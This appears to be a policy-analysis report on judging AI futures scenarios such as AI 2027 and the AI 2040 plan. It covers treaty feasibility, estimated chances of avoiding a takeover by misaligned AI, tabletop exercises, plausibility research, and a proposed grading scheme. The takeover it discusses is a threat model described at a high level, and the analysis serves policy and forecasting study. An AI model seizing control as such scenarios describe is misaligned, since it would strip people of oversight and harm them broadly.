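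Political assumptions are easy to miss for the same reason. One reader, commenting on the launch of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, asked why the American government would leave such dangerous technology in private hands when it could take over the companies. The reader also doubted that politicians would see AI and relations with China as one issue. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he regrets that the scenario has little important domestic regulation before the deal, and that he now thinks a deal is more likely if America regulates its own companies first. A year's work on the scenario had not settled the order of its two biggest steps, but writing them out in sequence made the mistake easier to discuss.

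Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, says that no rival plan has had a public scenario nearly as detailed. He wants scenarios for an indefinite halt, an international AI project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and a treaty that limits AI chips. Until these exist, the plans will be hard to compare fairly. Critics have more to attack in a detailed plan, but its authors may also dismiss a shorter plan for gaps that nobody has tried to fill.

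### Do too many things have to go right?

Mowshowitz quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, as saying he first thought too many unlikely things had to go right for *Plan A* to work, but then decided this showed how hard the problem was, not that the plan was bad. The same complaint would count directly against *AI 2027*, because that scenario was supposed to be a best guess.

Advice can be good even if people are unlikely to follow it. Only about one in twenty smokers who try to quit without help are still not smoking a year later, but doctors are right to recommend quitting. That recommendation would be harder to defend if most people who did quit gained nothing from it. So the objection is weak against the steps a government would take by adopting the plan, and much stronger against the steps that have to go well afterwards.

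The authors expect some of those to go badly. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan. Hamamoto reports Lifland's estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, for different plans begun in early 2029:

| Plan | Chance of avoiding a takeover |
|---|---|
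| Verified deal with China (*Plan A*) | 72% |
| American regulation without a deal | 45% |
| Race at nearly full speed | 25% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but they help to show when the objection matters. If the alternative is a race, a campaign that raised the chance of a deal by one percentage point would reduce the risk of takeover by 0.01 × 47, or about 0.5 points. If the same campaign could instead raise the chance of American regulation by three points, it would reduce the risk by 0.03 × 20, or 0.6 points. Regulation would then be the better thing to campaign for, even though the deal is the better plan. A plan's low chance of adoption therefore matters when people decide where to put their effort.

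A deal that fails could also leave the world worse off than no deal. Larsen describes Tom Davidson's objection that the plan accumulates "dry tinder", meaning a growing stock of chips that can't be used to speed up AI research while the deal lasts. If the deal collapsed, countries could race much faster than before. Suppose there is a 90% chance of avoiding a takeover if the deal holds, but only 10% if it collapses. With Lifland's 25% for a race, a deal is worth trying if it has more than a 19% chance of holding:

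(25 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10) = 19%

To do as well as American regulation, at 45%, the deal would need a 44% chance of holding. Putting data centres where a rival can destroy them is meant to make the deal's collapse less dangerous, which would lower both thresholds.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give either country a reason to stay in the deal as its leaders, technology and relative power change. Inspections also require some trust, for instance in the first declarations of chips and in whoever settles disputes. The objection is serious because, after the deal is adopted, better equipment can make cheating harder but can't stop a president who thinks the deal has become a bad bargain from withdrawing openly.

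### What do tabletop exercises add?

In a tabletop exercise, different people play the president, the Chinese leadership and the companies, so no single author decides what everyone does. The AI Futures Project says this is one reason its exercises are useful. Because each player follows the incentives of their role, the resulting story is roughly in equilibrium without an author having to think of every move. Players can also take offence, misunderstand each other or panic, which a writer looking for sensible moves might leave out.

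Exercises help only if the organisers accept the result. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American military exercise, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank 16 American warships in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and later restricted what he could do. An exercise that tests a policy can go wrong in the same way if the person running it wants the policy to succeed.

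Repeating an exercise is better than running it once, but the results are still imprecise. If a treaty survives in 14 of 20 games, its true survival rate in such games could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The rate also depends on who plays. People who spend a day playing a game about superintelligence probably take the idea seriously already, and many politicians don't. The organisers of an exercise on *Plan A* could give the president's role to a former official who thinks superintelligence is science fiction, and see whether anyone proposes the treaty.

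## How can a scenario be graded before its dates arrive?

A government that waits for a scenario's dates to pass before judging it will judge it too late to act on it. Researchers who study the future have therefore proposed standards for judging scenarios in advance, most commonly plausibility.

### What the published standards measure

In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek and colleagues (2013) call a scenario sufficiently plausible if it holds enough evidence to count as "occurrable". Like Betz, they ask for positive evidence that a scenario could happen. A scenario can meet this standard and still be very unlikely.

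Planners often prefer plausibility to probability because probabilities have to cover every outcome. Shell, which made scenario planning famous, avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s partly because nobody can list everything that might happen over several decades. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, argue that planners shouldn't have to choose between the two, though they call their proposals tentative. A planner could use plausibility to decide which futures to write about and probability to decide how much to spend on each.

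The case against plausibility as a criterion is that people judge it by comparing a story with what they already know, so it may exclude the surprises that scenarios are supposed to reveal. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested this on 264 people with university degrees. Each person studied diagrams of what drives British house prices and COVID-19 deaths, saw a recent figure for each, and gave a high and a low value for a later date. The researchers asked some people for "probable" values, others for "plausible" values and others for "surprising" values. The table shows the average gap between the high and low house prices.

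| Word in the question | Simple diagram | Complex diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | £66,000 | £85,000 |
| Plausible | £100,000 | £83,000 |
| Surprising | £174,000 | £213,000 |

Only "surprising" made a large difference. Overall, "plausible" produced a slightly wider gap than "probable" for house prices, and for COVID-19 deaths the difference could have been due to chance. In a questionnaire afterwards, people also gave the two words similar meanings. Someone who calls a scenario plausible may therefore be giving it a rough probability without realising it. The participants weren't experts, and a wider range isn't necessarily more accurate, but the result casts doubt on using plausibility as a test separate from probability.

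The most relevant review for AI is *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed and checked the work. They rate the signals that people use to predict when AGI will arrive, giving "high" to trends in computing power, investment, and the general shift towards earlier forecasts, and "low" to predictions of specific dates.

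These ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, and Sarma and colleagues say the ratings don't measure accuracy. Even the independence is debatable, since investment gets a high rating although, according to the review, the companies spending the most are often the ones making the boldest claims about timing.

The review also reports a dispute about scenarios with dated milestones. Supporters say critics have to name the milestone they doubt, while skeptics say plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. Both are right, because listing the steps makes a scenario easier to criticise but not more probable. For planning, Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing scenarios that are plausible, important and hard to prepare for, much as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

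Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed 59 papers from the previous decade, 21 of them mainly about AI. They found five main uses for scenarios:

- learning what people need and value
- helping marginalised groups imagine the future of technology
- prompting ethical reflection
- anticipating threats
- exploring how people might react to a technology before its launch

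The review does not list forecasting as a purpose of scenarios. A scenario that helps hospital patients explain what they fear about a medical AI is useful even if none of its events happen. The review also examines how much researchers let ordinary people take part. Participation may reveal risks that experts overlook, but it doesn't measure a scenario's accuracy.

Leopoldina (2016), Germany's national academy of sciences, says energy scenarios should be scientifically valid, unbiased, transparent and comprehensible, so that outside experts can check the data, models and assumptions. *AI 2027* did well on transparency because it published its timelines model, which allowed critics to find serious faults in it. Their criticism helped improve the forecasts, but the faults also show that a transparent model can be wrong.

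### Do good marks predict accuracy?

Nobody appears to have shown that scenarios that score higher on any of these standards come true more often. Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios*, says that earlier research had not explored the foundations of plausibility, and describes an experiment on how people judge it. Such experiments can show what makes a scenario seem plausible, but readers who agree with each other could all be wrong.

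The author's expertise may not help much in grading a scenario either. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines that found experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts' or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

Energy scenarios whose dates have passed show how scenarios can go wrong. *Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (Gharde, Mander and colleagues, 2026) compared over 80 British scenarios from 2000 to 2009 with what happened. Britain's energy demand fell from the equivalent of 147 million tonnes of oil in 2002 to 116 million in 2022, and only one scenario had included demand that low. Many scenarios had coal power stations capturing carbon dioxide on a large scale by 2022, but Britain never built such a system and has since stopped using coal for electricity. Renewable energy grew more than tenfold, which was more than in most of the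 scenarios.

Coal with carbon capture would probably have passed a plausibility check. At a workshop in February 2026, one energy modeller said it had been reasonable to expect the technology to succeed, because oil companies had used it for years and it was "basically just pipes and compressors". Participants also said that researchers had treated large cuts in demand as politically motivated, but assumptions of more driving and flying as neutral. As far as we know, nobody graded these scenarios for plausibility at the time, but if someone had, the future that didn't happen might well have scored higher.

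Gharde and colleagues think that the organisations paying for the scenarios helped to narrow what researchers explored. Funders may narrow AI scenarios too. A government may not want to publish a future in which its own policy fails, and a campaign group may not want to publish one in which the danger goes away without its help.

The energy scenarios could also provide the missing test. Researchers could hide the country and dates, ask engineers to grade each scenario, and check whether the ones with better grades came closer to actual demand. Hiding the country matters because anyone who knows what happened in Britain will find that outcome easy to believe.

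### A grading procedure

The following procedure is this report's own synthesis of the philosophers' work on possibility, the experiments on judgement and the record of past scenarios. Nobody has tested whether its grades predict a scenario's accuracy.

1. Identify what the scenario claims to be. It may be about what will happen, what could happen, or how to reach a goal. Its outcome also needs a clear definition. In a 2023 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

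2. List the essential steps. One way to find them is to delete each event in turn and ask whether the main outcome would still follow. *AI 2027* can't reach its takeover without AI that is good at research, but it might reach it without the Chinese theft.

3. Rate the support for each step. The best support is an observed case, followed by a close analogue, a model, and the story alone. The rating should apply to the step as the story words it, not to a more modest version.

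4. Check that the steps are consistent together. Nordmann, in *(Im)Plausibility2*, explains one difficulty, which is that a reader has to judge what is plausible in a world that is itself only assumed. Today's executives may be a poor guide to the committee's vote in *AI 2027*, for example, because AI does most of OpenBrain's research by then. It is easier to check whether the company has enough chips, staff and months for everything it does.

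5. Vary the details and see whether the outcome survives. It is best to change one thing at a time and let someone other than the author decide what happens next.

6. Look for rival stories that fit the same evidence. Sarma and colleagues describe a view in which shortages of hardware, data or ideas leave a decade or more between AI that can fully automate AI research and superintelligence. This fits the rapid progress of 2026 about as well as *AI 2027* does. The two views differ mainly about what happens after AI has automated the research, so faster coding today is weak evidence for either.

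7. Find stated probabilities and checkable dates. A prediction that AI will replace programmers by 2028 could mean that a suitable system exists in a laboratory, that companies use it, or that programmers lose their jobs. These could happen years apart.

Checking dates is also harder because predictions can affect what happens. Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, came true partly because chip companies planned around it. A frightening AI scenario might turn out wrong because governments read it and prevented its ending. Authors should therefore say what they expect if nobody acts on the warning, as well as what they expect overall.

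### Four grades

The procedure gives a scenario four grades, one for each kind of credit it can earn. The possibility grade depends on the weakest essential step, because a chain of events can't be more possible than its least possible event.

| Grade for | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Every essential step has happened or has a close analogue | The least supported step rests on a model | At least one essential step rests on the story alone |
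| Mechanism | Other people have changed one cause at a time, and the outcome changed as the story implies | Outsiders can follow and dispute the main causes | Readers can't tell what each cause contributes |
| Probability | The probabilities come from a method with a good record on similar events | Some dated predictions have done fairly well | The numbers are judgements that nobody can check soon |
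| Use in planning | It can expose flaws in a plan across several futures | It can expose flaws in one future or one plan | It gives planners nothing to test |

A scenario gets "none" if it makes no such claim. The next table shows the grades for *AI 2027*, the "Take-Off" scenario from the UK's 2026 set, and *AI 2040*.

| Grade for | *AI 2027* | UK Take-Off | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | **Weak.** The takeover rests on the story alone, though the earlier steps have better support | **Moderate.** AI that beats experts at virtually everything by 2030 rests on models, and the story claims severe risks but no takeover | **Weak.** Inspections have precedents, but safe control of superintelligence rests on the story alone |
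| Mechanism | **Moderate.** Critics can examine the research loop and the race, but the two endings differ in several ways at once | **Weak.** No other scenario in the set has such fast progress, so readers can't see what the race between countries adds | **Moderate.** It gives other countries reasons to join or cheat, but assumes that America chooses well |
| Probability | **Moderate** for the pace of AI, **weak** for takeover. Its authors put events up to August 2026 at 70–90% of its speed, but this reveals little about the ending | **None.** GO-Science deliberately gives no likelihoods | **Weak.** The authors estimate the odds of adoption and success, but nobody can check most of the predictions unless governments adopt the plan |
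| Use in planning | **Moderate.** A company can test its security and its response to a warning, but mostly in one future | **Strong.** Departments can test a policy against this future and four slower ones | **Moderate.** It showed that work on inspection equipment must start by about 2028, but it examines only one plan |

A scenario with a weak grade for possibility may still be possible, and parts of it may have stronger support. The first half of *AI 2040* has better support because the United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other's missile sites in 1988. The scenario's grade is weak because it also requires humans to stay in control of machines far cleverer than they are.

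The British scenario gets a better possibility grade than *AI 2027* largely because it claims less. An official who concludes from it that a takeover is possible is relying on it for something it isn't meant to show.

Take-Off's strong planning grade measures only whether the scenario can expose a flaw in a policy. A department with a limited budget also needs to know how likely a takeoff is, but the scenario already gets no grade for probability, and lowering its planning grade for the same reason would penalise it twice. The strong grade also belongs to the set as a whole, and Take-Off would have been graded moderate if GO-Science had published it alone.

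A single total score would hide all of this. Suppose a strong grade is worth three points, a moderate grade two, a weak grade one, and no grade zero:

| Grade for | *AI 2027* | UK Take-Off | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mechanism | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Use in planning | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 6 |

All three scenarios get six points, but they are useful to different people. The British set is the best starting point for an official who wants to test an unemployment policy. An investor who wants to know how fast AI might improve will learn more from *AI 2027*; the British scenario gives no probability. The tie also depends on using *AI 2027*'s grade for takeover. With its grade for the pace of AI, it would score seven and come first.

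Adding the grades together also lets one strength make up for an unrelated weakness. A scenario could gain a point for helping officials find a gap in a policy, but this doesn't make its ending more probable.

### Where careful readers could disagree

The planning grade for *AI 2040* is the most debatable in the table. A reader could call the planning strong because writing the story revealed a missing technology and changed what the authors wanted governments to do now. But the plan depends on America making good choices for over a decade, which the story simply assumes, so a reader could also call it weak.

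Tabletop games could help settle this. The organisers could start each game in 2033, after the deal is in force, with a new president who dislikes it. Someone who shares that view should play the president, and the organisers should let the deal collapse if the players abandon it.

If the chance of avoiding a takeover is again 90% when the deal holds and 10% when it collapses, the deal needs a 19% chance of holding to be better than a race, and a 44% chance to be better than American regulation alone. Twenty games would give these rough ranges for the true survival rate:

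| Games in which the deal survives | Plausible survival rate | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 46–88% | The deal beats both alternatives |
| 6 of 20 | 12–54% | The games can't settle either comparison |
| 0 of 20 | 0–17% | The deal is worse than a race |

The first result would justify a strong grade, because the plan would have survived in several futures that its authors didn't control. With six survivals, the grade should stay moderate until someone runs more games. The last result would justify a weak grade, since the story would have hidden the plan's main flaw. These grades assume that players behave somewhat like real presidents, which is hard to check. A skeptic could reasonably want several groups of organisers to get the same result before changing the grade.

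### A short routine for readers

Most people won't follow seven steps before forming an opinion. A shorter routine can at least help them notice when a story makes its outcome seem more likely than the evidence justifies.

Before reading the scenario, the reader writes down how likely she thinks its main outcome is to happen by a particular date. She then reads a bare outline of the scenario, with its events, causes and evidence but no characters or scenes, and estimates again. Someone else should write the outline, because she would have to read the full story to write it herself. After reading the full scenario, she writes half a page about a different future that begins with the same events. Finally, she divides 100% probability among the scenario's outcome, the outcome she wrote about and everything else.

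Suppose she is estimating the chance of an AI takeover by 2035:

| When she estimates | Takeover by 2035 |
|---|---|
| Before reading | 8% |
| After the outline | 13% |
| After the full story | 21% |

The rise from 8% to 13% may be reasonable, since the outline contained causes and evidence she might not have known about. The further rise to 21% needs a separate reason, such as a technical note that the outline left out. If she can't find one, she should return to about 13%. In her rival story, AI might automate most coding but still depend on people for new ideas in 2035. She could give that 30%, which leaves 57% for everything else.

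Writing a rival story has the best experimental support, because the studies that Koehler reviewed tested something very similar. Requiring the probabilities to add up to 100% should prevent the inflated totals that Tetlock's experts gave, but the forecasting trial that taught this rule didn't measure its effect separately.

Derbyshire and colleagues' experiment suggests that a grader should make her rival story surprising, since the word "plausible" did little to widen people's estimates. The story can be simple, because diagrams with more causes didn't produce wider estimates either.

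The evidence for estimating before reading a scenario is only indirect. Tversky and Kahneman found that fewer students overestimated the probability of a combination of events when they had first estimated the probability of one of the events. A written estimate also stops the reader from misremembering what she thought before. But she may become attached to her first number, even if it was only a guess.

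Nobody appears to have tested whether reading an outline first reduces overestimation, or whether the whole routine works. Researchers could test the routine by giving it to half of a group and only the scenario to the other half, then comparing how accurately each half forecasts events over the following year. The routine might make some readers less accurate. When a reader's first estimate is far too low, a vivid story can improve it by raising it, and the routine would undo that improvement.
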